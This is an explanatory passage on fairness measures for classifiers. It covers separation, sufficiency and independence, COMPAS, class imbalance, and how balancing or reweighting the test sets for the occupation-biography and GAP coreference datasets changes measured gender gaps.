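Most fairness measures for classifiers check one of three conditions. The formulas below use Y for the gold label, Ŷ for the prediction and A for the group. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the probability of a positive prediction for someone in group a.

*Independence* means that the prediction is unrelated to the group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = men)

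Demographic parity, also called independence, requires a system to select the same proportion of each group, and the gap in selection rates measures how far a system is from it. Neither uses the gold labels, so a system can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully among the men and at random among the women.

*Separation* means that the prediction is unrelated to the group among people with the same gold label:

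P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = men), for every label y

With two labels, separation is the same as equalized odds. It compares true positive rates between groups for y = 1 and false positive rates for y = 0. Equal opportunity compares only the true positive rates.

*Sufficiency* reverses the roles of label and prediction. Among people with the same prediction, the gold label is unrelated to the group:

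P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = women) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = men), for every prediction ŷ

For ŷ = 1 this compares precision, and for ŷ = 0 it compares how often people the classifier labelled "not a nurse" are in fact nurses. If sufficiency holds, a reader can give a prediction the same weight whether it is about a woman or a man.

Accuracy doesn't fit under any of the three. The classifier in the first nurse table had the same accuracy for both genders, 87%, but failed independence, separation and sufficiency all at once. (Some papers list equal accuracy under independence, although one can't compute accuracy without the gold label.)

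If two groups have different base rates, a classifier that makes some false positives and finds at least some nurses can't have equal TPR, FPR and precision for both. Equal TPRs and FPRs make the first factor in the odds formula the same for both groups, so the group with the higher base rate has higher precision. Precision can be equal only if the FPR is zero, in which case it is 100% for both groups.

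Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used a rearranged version of the formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend:

FPR = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both findings were right. Chouldechova analysed data on 6,150 defendants, in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, the formula shows that if precision and TPR were equal across the groups, the FPR would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also had a higher TPR for Black defendants, which raised the ratio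 further.

ProPublica's measure matters to people who won't reoffend and want to avoid a harsher decision, while Northpointe's matters to judges who must interpret a rating, so a better formula can't settle the dispute. Chouldechova cautions that fairness is a social and ethical matter, and that a tool that meets one of these criteria may still do disproportionate harm depending on how people use it. Gold labels are also a concern here, for the same reasons as with toxicity.

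Separation and sufficiency conflict strictly only when both require exact equality between groups. If the base rates in the earlier example were 10% and 9% instead of 10% and 1%, precision would be 0.82 and 0.80, a gap that few people would worry about. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, study looser versions of both criteria, which limit how far the groups may differ.

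A test set balanced within labels gives every group the same base rate, so the conflict disappears from the results. It will return when recruiters use the system on real applicants, unless the groups have equal base rates there too. Precision on such a test set therefore poorly predicts how far a recruiter can trust the system's labels.

### Comparing a group with whom?

With two groups, one can subtract one group's score from the other's. With ten religions or six nationalities, the evaluator has to decide what to compare each group with. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language processing and found 26 extrinsic measures that compare groups. They showed that 22 of these are versions of three general forms:

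- A *pairwise* comparison takes the difference between every two groups and averages the differences.
- A *background* comparison takes the difference between each group and some reference set of examples.
- A *multi-group* comparison puts the scores of all groups into one function, such as the standard deviation or the range from lowest to highest.

Within each form, the evaluator chooses a score, such as the TPR, and a way to compare scores, such as the absolute difference. Many measures with different names differ only in these choices.

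The choice of background can bring composition back into a measure that was otherwise free of it. Two influential measures, called the False Positive Equality Difference and the False Negative Equality Difference, compare each group with the *whole* test set. Since the whole set includes the group itself, its score is an average in which large cells count for more. For the TPR,

group's TPR − overall TPR = (1 − w) × (group's TPR − everyone else's TPR)

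where w is the group's share of the examples that truly have the label. In the nurse example, 420 of 500 nurses get the right label, an overall TPR of 84%. Women are 6 points above it and men 24 points below. After the balancing, with 100 nurses of each gender, the overall TPR is 75%, and women are 15 points above it and men 15 below. The gap between women and men is 30 points in both cases.

The larger a group's share of a label, the closer it will seem to the norm, because its own members make up much of the data used to calculate the norm. Some measures avoid this by comparing a group with everyone else. With two groups, this is a pairwise comparison, but with more than two, the result depends on the proportions of the other groups. Han and colleagues describe gaps from the average performance across groups. If each group counts equally in this average, women are 15 points above it and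 men 15 points below, whether or not the test set is balanced. Han and colleagues also mention researchers who give larger groups more weight, which makes the result depend on the make-up of the test set again.

Adding up gaps also makes the score depend on the number of groups. Czarnowska and colleagues point out that the two Equality Difference measures sum the gaps over all groups without dividing by how many there are. Ten groups that are each 2 points from the overall rate give a score of 20, while five such groups give 10, even though each group's gap is the same. Dividing by the number of groups fixes this, but the average can hide a large gap when the system fails only one group out of many. Czarnowska and colleagues therefore recommend reporting every group's result.

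A ratio can make the same gap look large or small, depending on whether it compares miss rates or TPRs. If a system misses 1% of one group's positive cases and 2% of another's, the ratio of the miss rates is 2, but the ratio of the TPRs, 98% to 99%, is about 0.99. The difference is one percentage point with either measure.

Czarnowska and colleagues also tried the measures on three classifiers based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. For sentiment analysis, they filled sentence templates such as "I like {person}" with words for different groups, so every group had the same sentences and labels. Because the make-up was the same for every group, the measures could give different results only by capturing different behaviour, and some did. One classifier had a prominent gap in false negatives for sentences that mention cisgender people (those whose gender matches the one assigned at birth)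 but none in false positives, so measuring only false positives would have missed it.

They advise against reporting every available measure. Instead, an evaluator should first decide what question to ask, which determines the form of comparison, then pick a score that counts the harmful kind of error, and only then settle details such as whether to use differences or ratios. For sentiment, they suggest that misreading positive sentences about a group as negative may be the more harmful error, because it can perpetuate negative stereotypes. The score to compare would then be the false negative rate, which is 1 − TPR.

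### Why one study recommends accuracy for imbalanced data

Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, seem to contradict the rule about cells. They find that gaps in TPR, which they call equal opportunity, are *more* sensitive than gaps in accuracy to class imbalance, where far more examples have one label than the other. They conclude that gaps in accuracy and in selection rates are the most reliable for imbalanced data.

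The nurse table in the first section had eight counts, four for each gender. For a test set of 56 examples, there are 553,270,671 ways to fill in such a table. Brzezinski and colleagues generated all of them, treated each as equally likely, and calculated six kinds of gap for each. They then looked at how the values of each gap were distributed at different proportions of positives (examples that truly have the label) and different relative group sizes.

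At the most extreme setting, only 2 of the 56 examples are positive. With one in each group, each TPR can only be 0 or 1, so the gap can only be −1, 0 or 1. When positives are rare, the TPR gap can therefore take only a few values and is much more likely to be exactly zero. Accuracy can still take many values because it uses all of a group's examples. If one group has no positives, its TPR is undefined.

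This concerns the spread of possible values, whereas the rule about cells concerns the expected value for one fixed system. If a classifier finds 80% of nurses of either gender and is tested on one female nurse and one male nurse, it gets both right or both wrong 68% of the time, for a gap of 0. The gap is +1 in 16% of such tests and −1 in another 16%. The average gap is zero, as it would be with 1,000 nurses of each gender, but sampling error can put the gap in a single two-nurse test far from zero.

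The enumeration also could not have shown how composition shifts the accuracy gap. Counting every table equally treats the two groups symmetrically, so the accuracy gap averages out to zero at every setting. The 12-point gap in the earlier example arose because women and men had different label mixes and the classifier was more accurate on one label than the other.

Brzezinski and colleagues then ran an experiment on real data that also left out this effect. They drew subsets of 1,100 people from a census income dataset, varied the share of high earners, and compared women with men. Each subset had the same share of women among high earners as among low earners, so women and men had equal base rates. As in the enumeration, gaps in accuracy and selection rate were the most stable, and TPR gaps became unstable when there were few high earners. At the lowest share, 1%, a subset had 11 high earners,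 and only a third of the data went into the test set.

They also trained new classifiers on each subset. A random forest, a standard type of classifier, found about 3% of high earners when they made up 1% of the data, and 30% when they made up 10%. The classifier itself changed because it had very few high earners to learn from, so no measure could be expected to stay the same.

Their recommendation therefore makes sense when the groups have similar base rates and positives are scarce. In the biographies, nurses are mostly women, so the accuracy gap may be precise but partly measure how jobs are divided between women and men. Brzezinski and colleagues list this situation, in which a group is rare under some labels but not overall, as a topic for future work. When TPR gaps are too noisy, collecting more examples for the small cells is safer than switching to accuracy, which gives a steadier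 number but measures something different.

In the table below, the *group mix* is the number of examples from each group, with the share of each label within every group held constant. The *label mix* is the share of each label within a group. The answers are for the expected gap of a fixed system when examples are added or removed at random within each combination of group and label.

| Gap in | Question it answers | Does the group mix move it? | Does the label mix move it? |
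|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | Does the system find people who have the label equally often? | No | No |
| FPR, two labels | Does it wrongly give the label equally often? | No | No |
| FPR, one label against several others | Does it wrongly give the label equally often? | No | Yes, through the mix of the other labels |
| Accuracy | Does it give right answers equally often? | No | Yes, if some labels are easier or the TPR gap differs between labels |
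| Precision | Is the label equally trustworthy for each group? | No | Yes, unless the FPR is 0 |
| F1 | How well does it find the label, counting misses and false alarms? | No | Yes, through precision |
| Selection rate | Does each group get the outcome equally often? | No | Yes, unless TPR and FPR are equal |
| TPR, group against the whole test set | How far is a group from the overall rate? | Yes | Yes, through the group's share of the label |

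## Occupation classification: one model, three test sets

The biographies in the running example come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that start with two capitalised words (like a full name), followed by "is a" and a job title. After removing duplicates, they had 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They split each occupation into 65% for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing, so that the test set would include enough people of each gender even in the occupations where one gender is rarest.

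Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, list how many women and men the training data contain in each occupation. Some of their counts, with totals added up from the full list, are:

| Occupation | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 2,384 | 183 | 93% |
| Nurse | 11,189 | 1,127 | 91% |
| Physician | 13,156 | 13,492 | 49% |
| Professor | 34,618 | 42,130 | 45% |
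| Surgeon | 1,308 | 7,521 | 15% |
| Rapper | 88 | 823 | 10% |
| All 28 occupations | 118,698 | 138,780 | 46% |

The data contain roughly equal numbers of women and men overall, but the numbers within occupations are far from equal. For example, nurses make up 9.4% of the women and 0.8% of the men.

### Gaps that follow an occupation's gender mix

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier. The simplest records which words occur in a biography, ignoring their order, and gives each word a weight for each occupation. The second averages the word vectors, and the third is a neural network that processes the words in sequence. For each classifier, they calculated the TPR gap between women and men in every occupation.

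The simplest classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but only 11.6% of those it recognised. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the rarer gender's share of an occupation always shrinks in this way when that gender also has the lower true positive rate, and they call this compounding the imbalance.

The 11.6% depends on the proportion of women among the surgeons in the test set. Whatever that proportion, the ratio of women to men among the surgeons the classifier recognises is 54.5/71, or about 0.77, times the ratio in the test set. If half the surgeons had been women, women would have made up 43% of those recognised.

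As with surgeons, the rarer gender in an occupation tended to have the lower TPR. Across the 28 occupations, the correlation between the TPR gap and the share of women was 0.85 for the simplest classifier, 0.86 for the averaged vectors and 0.82 for the neural network. De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated ten rounds of selection, in which only the people correctly recognised in one round enter the next. The rarer gender's share shrank in every round. The simulation assumes that the gap keeps widening as a gender becomes rarer, following a straight line fitted to the 28 occupations.

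To test how much the classifiers relied on explicit signs of gender, the researchers removed first names from the test biographies and swapped words such as "she" and "he". This changed 5.5% of the simplest classifier's predictions, 12.2% of the averaged-vector classifier's and 4.6% of the neural network's. Some of the changes followed familiar stereotypes. Among the people whose occupation the simplest classifier identified correctly only after the swap, it had previously labelled 14.7% of the female rappers as models and 7.1% of the male paralegals as attorneys.

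They then trained new versions of the classifiers on biographies without first names, pronouns or titles such as "Mrs". Overall accuracy stayed about the same and the TPR gaps shrank, but some remained very large. The correlations with the share of women also fell, though only to between 0.71 and 0.74.

The remaining words still carried information about gender. A neural network correctly predicted the subject's gender for 68.2% of biographies without these words, on a set with equally many women and men in each occupation, where guessing would be right half the time. The words it relied on most included "women", "husband" and "mother". Without pronouns, the occupation classifier also gave more attention to "women".

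De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for the remaining differences. Men and women may describe themselves differently, or they may have different specialities within an occupation. For example, if female surgeons more often worked in fields that are hard to distinguish from general medicine, a classifier could miss more of them without using gender.

### Nine measures on three test sets

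The TPR gap is one of the few measures that changing the number of women and men in a test set leaves alone. Orgad and Belinkov examined what happens to others. They trained a single classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, on the original training data and scored it on three test sets:

- the original test set, in which most occupations are uneven
- a set balanced within labels by *repeating* biographies of the rarer gender in each occupation (oversampling)
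- a set balanced within labels by *removing* biographies of the commoner gender (subsampling)

They summarised the gaps in TPR, FPR and precision in two ways. The first is the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women in the training data. A positive value means the measure tends to be higher for women in occupations with many women. The second is the sum of the sizes of all 28 gaps. They also calculated one score each for separation, sufficiency and independence, where 0 means the classifier meets the criterion exactly.

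| Measure | Original | Repeating | Removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap, correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| TPR gap, sum | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| FPR gap, correlation | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| FPR gap, sum | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Precision gap, correlation | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89* |
| Precision gap, sum | 1.87 | 2.59* | 3.69* |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23* | 0.35* |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74* | 9.15* |
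| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01* | 0.01* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the original test set (p < 0.05).

The TPR gaps barely changed across the three test sets. On each set they sum to about 2.4, an average of 8 or 9 percentage points for each of the 28 occupations. The FPR gaps also barely changed, although balancing could have affected them by changing the mix of the other 27 occupations used to calculate each occupation's FPR.

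Every other measure changed considerably. The correlation for precision went from strongly positive to strongly negative, although only the −0.89 differs significantly from the original value. Someone who measured only this correlation would conclude from the original test set that the classifier's labels are more trustworthy for women in female-dominated occupations, and from either balanced set that the opposite is true.

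### Why the precision gap changes sign

A hypothetical classifier shows how this can happen. It correctly identifies 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses, and it wrongly labels 3% of other women and 0.5% of other men as nurses. It is therefore more likely to label a woman as a nurse than a man, whether or not the person is one. The table applies these rates to 20,000 women and 20,000 men, first with base rates close to those in the biographies and then with the same base rate for both groups.

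| | Women, 10% nurses | Men, 1% nurses | Women, 5% nurses | Men, 5% nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 2,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct "nurse" labels | 1,800 | 140 | 900 | 700 |
| Wrong "nurse" labels | 540 | 99 | 570 | 95 |
| Precision | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88 |

In the first set, precision is 18 points higher for women. The classifier makes far more false positives among women, but the set has so many female nurses that most of the "nurse" labels given to women are still correct. When base rates are equal, women lose this advantage, and their higher false positive rate brings their precision 27 points below men's.

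Orgad and Belinkov give the same explanation for their result. A classifier trained on data in which over 90% of nurses are women assigns women to nursing too readily. This lowers its precision for women in nursing on a balanced test set, but the large number of actual female nurses in the original set hides the effect. The same happens to men in male-dominated occupations.

Both results are correct. If a recruiter's applicants resemble the original test set, a "nurse" label is more likely to be right for a woman than for a man. The balanced sets compare the labels when women and men are equally likely to be nurses, which shows that the classifier overuses the label for women. The FPR gap shows this even on the original test set.

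### Comparing each group with the pooled data

The separation score falls because Orgad and Belinkov compare each gender's predictions with those for both genders pooled together, and the pooled results depend on how many examples come from each gender. A direct comparison of women with men wouldn't have this problem. Separation requires equal error rates for women and men with the same occupation, and changing the number of examples in each cell doesn't change those rates on average.

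For every true occupation, they take the distribution of the classifier's predictions for one gender and calculate how far it is from the pooled distribution. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over possible predictions of p × ln(p / q)

Here *p* is the share of the gender that gets a given prediction, and *q* is the share of the pooled data that gets it. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same. The score is the sum of the divergences for both genders and all occupations.

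The invented classifier can illustrate this if nurses have only two possible predictions, "nurse" and "not a nurse":

| | 91% of nurses are women | 50% of nurses are women |
|---|---|---|
| Women's TPR | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Men's TPR | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Pooled TPR | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Women's divergence from the pool | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Men's divergence from the pool | 0.118 | 0.028 |
| Sum | 0.120 | 0.065 |

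As with the Equality Difference measures in the previous section, the larger group is closer to the pooled TPR. Before balancing, the men are 18 points from it, and afterwards each gender is 10 points from it. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so one gap of 20 points adds more to the score than two gaps of 10. Balancing therefore nearly halves the score, even though the classifier treats female and male nurses the same way as before.

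In the actual experiment, the separation score fell much further, to 10% of its original value with repeating and 15% with removing. The changed mix of the pool explains why the score fell, but probably not the full size of the drop. The sum of the classifier's TPR gaps stayed at about 2.4, so the lower score does not show that it treats women and men nearly alike.

The independence score fell because balancing within labels gives women and men the same mix of occupations. The score compares the occupations that the classifier predicts for each gender with those it predicts for everyone. In the original test set, women and men have different mixes of occupations, so even a perfect classifier would give them different predictions. After balancing, only differences caused by the classifier's errors remain.

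### Two balanced sets that disagree

A model satisfies sufficiency if, among people given the same predicted occupation, the mix of true occupations is the same for each gender. The score compares the true occupations of, say, the women labelled as nurses with those of everyone labelled as a nurse. Like precision, it depends on base rates, so it should change when the test set is balanced. But repeating examples to balance the set lowered the score from 1.94 to 0.74, while removing examples raised it to 9.15.

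Orgad and Belinkov describe the results for removing as mixed. Two explanations seem plausible, though neither comes from their paper.

Balancing the genders by removing biographies leaves some groups almost empty. The training data contain 88 female rappers, and the test set is a little over a third as large, so it should contain about 34. Removal would cut the male rappers from about 317 to 34. With so few rappers of each gender, a few unusual mistakes can make the two groups look different, and because a divergence can't be negative, these chance differences tend to push the score up. Repeating the women's biographies instead would show each one about nine times and keep all the men. This adds no information about women, but it avoids discarding data about men.

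Sparse cells probably aren't the main cause, because they should also have inflated the separation score, which uses the same biographies and the same kind of distance. That score was only 0.12 higher with removing than with repeating, while the sufficiency score was 8.41 higher.

The other explanation is that the two methods change how common each occupation is in opposite ways. Suppose there are 1,000 nurses, of whom 910 are women and 90 are men. Repeating the men until there are 910 gives 1,820 nurses, while removing women until there are 90 leaves 180. An evenly split occupation of 1,000 people stays near 1,000 either way. Repeating therefore makes lopsided occupations more common relative to evenly split ones, and removing makes them much rarer.

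The counts that Han and colleagues list can be used to estimate how large this side effect is in the biographies. The counts are for the training data, but the test set should have nearly the same proportions.

| | Original | Repeating | Removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, as a share of all biographies | 4.8% | 6.9% | 1.2% |
| Professors, as a share of all biographies | 29.8% | 26.1% | 36.0% |
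| Physicians for every nurse | 2.2 | 1.2 | 11.7 |

Both balanced sets have equal numbers of female and male nurses, but their ratios of physicians to nurses are very different. The set balanced by removing examples has almost 12 physicians for every nurse. If the classifier sometimes mistakes female physicians for nurses, these mistakes can easily outnumber the real female nurses in that set.

The invented classifier above would have a precision of 0.69 for women and 0.91 for men if nurses were 6.9% of each gender. If they were 1.2%, its precision would be 0.27 for women and 0.63 for men. The gap would grow from 22 points to 36, although both test sets are perfectly balanced within labels and the error rates are the same. The real results differ in the same direction, with precision gaps that add up to 2.59 with repeating and 3.69 with removing. But the calculation covers only one occupation.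 Occupations that are already fairly even, such as professor, become more common after removing, which should raise their precision.

One could test the two explanations by drawing random subsets of different sizes while holding each occupation's share constant. If the score stayed high even in large subsets, the label mix would be responsible.

Orgad and Belinkov recommend balancing the test set for occupation prediction because, they argue, a dataset used to measure a model's bias should itself be as unbiased as possible. Their table shows that this advice is incomplete for precision and sufficiency. An evaluator who follows it could report a sufficiency score of 0.74 or 9.15, depending on the balancing method, which the word "balanced" doesn't specify.

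Han and colleagues distinguish two ways to balance a dataset by gender. *Conditional balance* equalises the genders within each occupation but keeps each occupation's share of the total. *Joint balance* makes every combination of gender and occupation equally common. They applied both to the training data and left the test set unchanged, the reverse of Orgad and Belinkov's experiment.

The TPR gaps of an ordinary classifier shrank as the training data moved from the original mix towards joint balance. They widened again when the data went past balance, so that the rare combinations became the common ones. The TPR gap therefore does respond to the composition of the training data.

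### The same biographies and newer models

The classifiers in both studies are long outdated, so their gaps are a poor guide to how current systems perform. But researchers still use the biographies to test language models, usually by putting a biography in a prompt and asking for the occupation. Because the texts come from public web pages, a model's training data may include some of them, along with the sentences that name the occupations.

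Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, tested 16 open models this way, all small by current standards. They drew 30,000 biographies at random from the test set and report that 46.1% are of women and 30.0% are of professors, but they don't give the number of women and men in each occupation. Those counts matter a great deal for their measure of unfairness, which is the *total variation distance* between the occupations a model predicts for women and those it predicts for men. This distance is the share of one gender's predictions that would have to change to match the other's.

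A model that never made a mistake would have a distance of about 23% on these data, because 47% of women but 24% of men in the training data work in the 11 occupations more common among women. Fifteen of the 16 models had distances between 20.7% and 28.7%. The most accurate model, Gemma2-9B, was right 74.6% of the time and had a distance of 23.5%, almost the same as a perfect classifier's.

The model with by far the smallest distance, 13.3%, classified only 28.7% of the occupations correctly. Kher and colleagues use the distance to test a method that selects a model by trading accuracy against fairness. If the user gives fairness enough weight, this model is the best choice by that standard despite its low accuracy.

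Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, found that Llama 3.1 correctly identified the occupations of 76.4% of women and 69.2% of men. They describe their test set only as a "lightweight version" of the biographies. Without knowing how many women and men it includes in each occupation, readers can't tell whether the model handles women's biographies better or whether more of the women have occupations that are easy to recognise. The root mean square of the TPR gaps, an average that gives large gaps extra weight, was 28.5 points. Some occupations must therefore have had very large gaps, but chance could explain part of their size if the lightweight set has few women or few men in those occupations.

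Other recent studies use TPR gaps, which are easier to interpret without a description of the test set, though readers still need the cell sizes to judge how precise the gaps are. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) compares the TPRs of women and men for two older models, BERT and GPT-2, before and after debiasing. It names the dataset but gives no counts for the test biographies.

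In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied what happens when a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is repeatedly trained on biographies it wrote. Their human-written training set has the same number of biographies for each occupation, which doesn't mean it has equal numbers of women and men. At test time, the model has to choose between the true occupation and one similar alternative, such as nurse and physician.

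When the model continued the openings of real biographies, its overall TPR gap score rose from 13.2 to 20.4 after four rounds and was 19.4 after the fifth. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the score peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that training on such text consistently amplifies bias, but the second set of scores supports this much less clearly than the first.

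*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) combines the training, validation and test biographies and uses 391,895 of them to audit a version of Llama 3.1 without additional training on the task. Each audit covers people whose true occupations belong to one sector, and counts a prediction as positive if the model names one chosen occupation in that sector. The shares of women and men with a positive prediction therefore depend on the proportion of each who have that occupation. Even a perfect model would give different shares in a sector where, for example, most nurses are women and most surgeons are men.

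*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* instead compared true positive rates by the perceived gender of the first name in a biography. Llama 3.1 recognised pastors more often when they had masculine names and dietitians more often when they had feminine ones.

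## Building or repairing the test set

Anyone who plans to measure a gap has to decide what it should show before collecting any text. A test set balanced within labels suits checking whether the system treats similar cases alike, for example whether it is equally likely to recognise a female and a male nurse as nurses when their biographies are equally clear. A test set with the natural mix of cases suits measuring what the system's users will experience.

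*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) also starts with the goal, and separates showing that a disparity exists from finding its causes. One of its examples is a study of five commercial speech recognition systems, which made many more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. Because the study compared people saying the same words, the systems' models of which words tend to follow each other couldn't explain the difference, and the fault almost certainly lay in their models of sound. But matched recordings don't measure how many errors each group meets in daily use, when people choose their own words.

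### Two mixes, and results for every cell

Orgad and Belinkov recommend normalising a dataset before measuring bias with it. They favour balancing the data for occupation prediction, while other tasks might call for anonymising the texts or removing harmful words.

Zhang and colleagues object to evenly filled test sets. They conclude that WinoBias, the coreference test, is unsuitable for judging how a system performs on occupations in their natural proportions. WinoBias gives each of its 40 occupations 2.5% of its sentences, whereas in the American labour statistics used for comparison, teachers have a share of 6.9% and some occupations have less than 1%.

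This objection is about how often each occupation appears, since every occupation in WinoBias already has as many male pronouns as female ones. The objection matters when the gap differs between occupations. If a system fails women in only one rare occupation, that occupation still counts for a fortieth of the result, however few people work in it.

Neither mix can replace the other. Balancing within labels selects examples by both group and label, and Pfohl and colleagues show that such selection can make even the best possible model violate sufficiency. It is safest to report the results and number of examples for every cell and, where possible, the overall measures under both mixes. Readers can then calculate the result for a mix they choose.

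The invented classifier from the first nurse table has TPRs of 90% for women and 60% for men, and FPRs of 15% and 10%. Its precision was 80% for women and 40% for men on the original test set, and 50% for both after balancing. If 80% of the women and 70% of the men who apply for a nursing job at a hospital are nurses, and the error rates carry over to these applicants, precision will be 96% for women and 93% for men. The hospital can calculate this only if the evaluator reported the rates for each cell.

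### Removing, repeating and reweighting

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 nurses, 908 women and 92 men, which is close to the real proportions in the biographies. Three methods can give the genders equal influence without collecting new data.

*Removing* 816 randomly chosen women leaves 92 nurses of each gender. All the remaining texts are real and each counts once, so any software can handle the result. But the women's TPR is now computed from only 92 of the 908 available biographies, and it depends on which 92 the draw kept. Averaging the results of many random draws reduces this dependence.

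Removing examples can also change how common each occupation is, as it did in Orgad and Belinkov's subsampled set. Preventing this would mean discarding most of the data. Only 7% of the dietitians are men, so a set balanced by gender can keep at most 14% of the dietitians. To preserve each occupation's share, an evaluator would have to cut every other occupation to 14% as well.

*Repeating* each man's biography about ten times brings the men up to 908 rows and keeps all the women. If every man appears equally often, the men's TPR stays exactly the same, because the copies contain nothing new. The danger is in the error bars. The standard error of a TPR, which describes how far it typically strays by chance, is

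standard error = √(TPR × (1 − TPR) / number of examples)

Copying the records of 92 men until there are 908 does not test any additional men. At a true positive rate (TPR) of 70%, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points for 92 men and 1.5 points for 908. Software that treats the copies as different people will therefore report a 95% margin of about ±3 points when the correct one is about ±9.

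*Reweighting* keeps every example once but lets some count for more than others:

weight = target share of the cell / actual share of the cell

If the target mix is half women and half men, each woman gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.908 = 0.55 and each man gets 0.5 / 0.092 = 5.43. The evaluator then adds up weights wherever a measure would normally count examples. Each gender's TPR doesn't change, because everyone in a given cell has the same weight. Measures that combine cells, such as accuracy and precision, take the values they would have under the target mix.

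Uneven weights make a combined result less precise, because a few heavily weighted people can sway it. The *effective sample size* expresses this loss as the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights of the 1,000 nurses add up to 1,000, and the squares of the weights add up to about 2,993. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000,000 / 2,993, or about 334. With 990 women and 10 men, the effective sample size would be only about 40. Both figures assume that results vary about as much among the women as among the men.

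The formula also gives 334 for the repeated set, even though it has 1,816 rows, because repeating examples is a clumsy way of weighting them. The set made by removing women has 184 examples, so weighting makes better use of the data than removing. Weighting also avoids the risk that someone will mistake ten copies of the same man for ten separate examples, as can happen with repeating.

Weights also make it easier to control the mix of labels. If the target keeps nurses at their actual share of all biographies and splits them evenly between women and men, the weights for nurses are still 0.55 and 5.43, and the ratio of physicians to nurses stays the same. If the mix of expected users is known, the evaluator can also reweight the same results to match it.

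Weighting cannot correct for an empty cell, since its actual share is zero. Even when a cell has a few examples, weighting assumes that they represent the people who are missing.

### Collecting more examples

Collecting new examples for the small cells is the only repair that adds information about the people in them. Webster, Recasens and colleagues built a whole test set this way in *Mind the GAP* (2018). GAP contains 8,908 ambiguous pronoun-name pairs from Wikipedia, with equal numbers of feminine and masculine pronouns. In one text, Kathleen first appears when Theresa and Myra visit "her" in a prison, and the system has to work out that "her" means Kathleen.

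Existing corpora had too few feminine pronouns, which made up less than 25% of the gendered pronouns in the test portion of OntoNotes, the most widely used coreference corpus, and 12% in WikiCoref. OntoNotes also contains far more easy cases, such as repeated names, than ambiguous pronouns, so a good overall score could hide poor performance on the pronouns. WinoBias and a similar set, Winogender, had balanced pronouns but used sentences written for the test.

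The measured gap depended heavily on the corpus. An older rule-based system had an F1 score 5.5 points higher for feminine pronouns than for masculine ones on OntoNotes, but 9.9 points lower on GAP. The feminine pairs in OntoNotes came from 104 chains of mentions, compared with 403 for the masculine pairs, so a few long chains may have skewed the OntoNotes result.

The first automatic search for GAP found nine masculine passages for every feminine one, so Webster and colleagues sampled feminine passages more heavily until the ratio was even. They call this oversampling, but they drew different passages rather than repeating examples, which is how Orgad and Belinkov use the word. Webster and colleagues noticed that many of the feminine pronouns referred to characters in films and television.

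Human annotators then marked which name each pronoun referred to. In many passages with feminine pronouns they chose both names, because both belonged to the same person, for example a stage name and a married name. Webster and colleagues discarded these passages as unambiguous. This left fewer feminine than masculine passages again, so they removed masculine ones to match. After this and other filtering, 4,454 of the 8,604 annotated passages remained, each with two names that the pronoun might refer to.

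### Equal numbers, unequal difficulty

Balancing the number of feminine and masculine pronouns in GAP didn't make the two halves equally hard. In *The Gap on GAP*, Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2020) marked every personal name in the 2,000 test passages. The feminine passages had 6.30 names on average and the masculine ones 5.55, so a system had more wrong names to choose from in the feminine passages. The correct name was also further from the pronoun in feminine passages, where it was on average the 2.32nd closest name, compared with the 1.86th closest in masculine ones.

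To test whether this alone could create a gap, Kocijan and colleagues ran simple programs that ignore gender. They divided each program's accuracy on feminine passages by its accuracy on masculine ones, so a ratio of 1 means no gap.

| Rule for choosing a name | Ratio, all passages equal | Ratio, after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one at random | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Pick the closest to the pronoun | 0.78 | 1.00 |
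| Pick the second closest | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Pick the third closest | 1.35 | 1.01 |

A program that always picks the closest name looks heavily biased against women, and one that always picks the third closest looks heavily biased against men, though neither uses gender.

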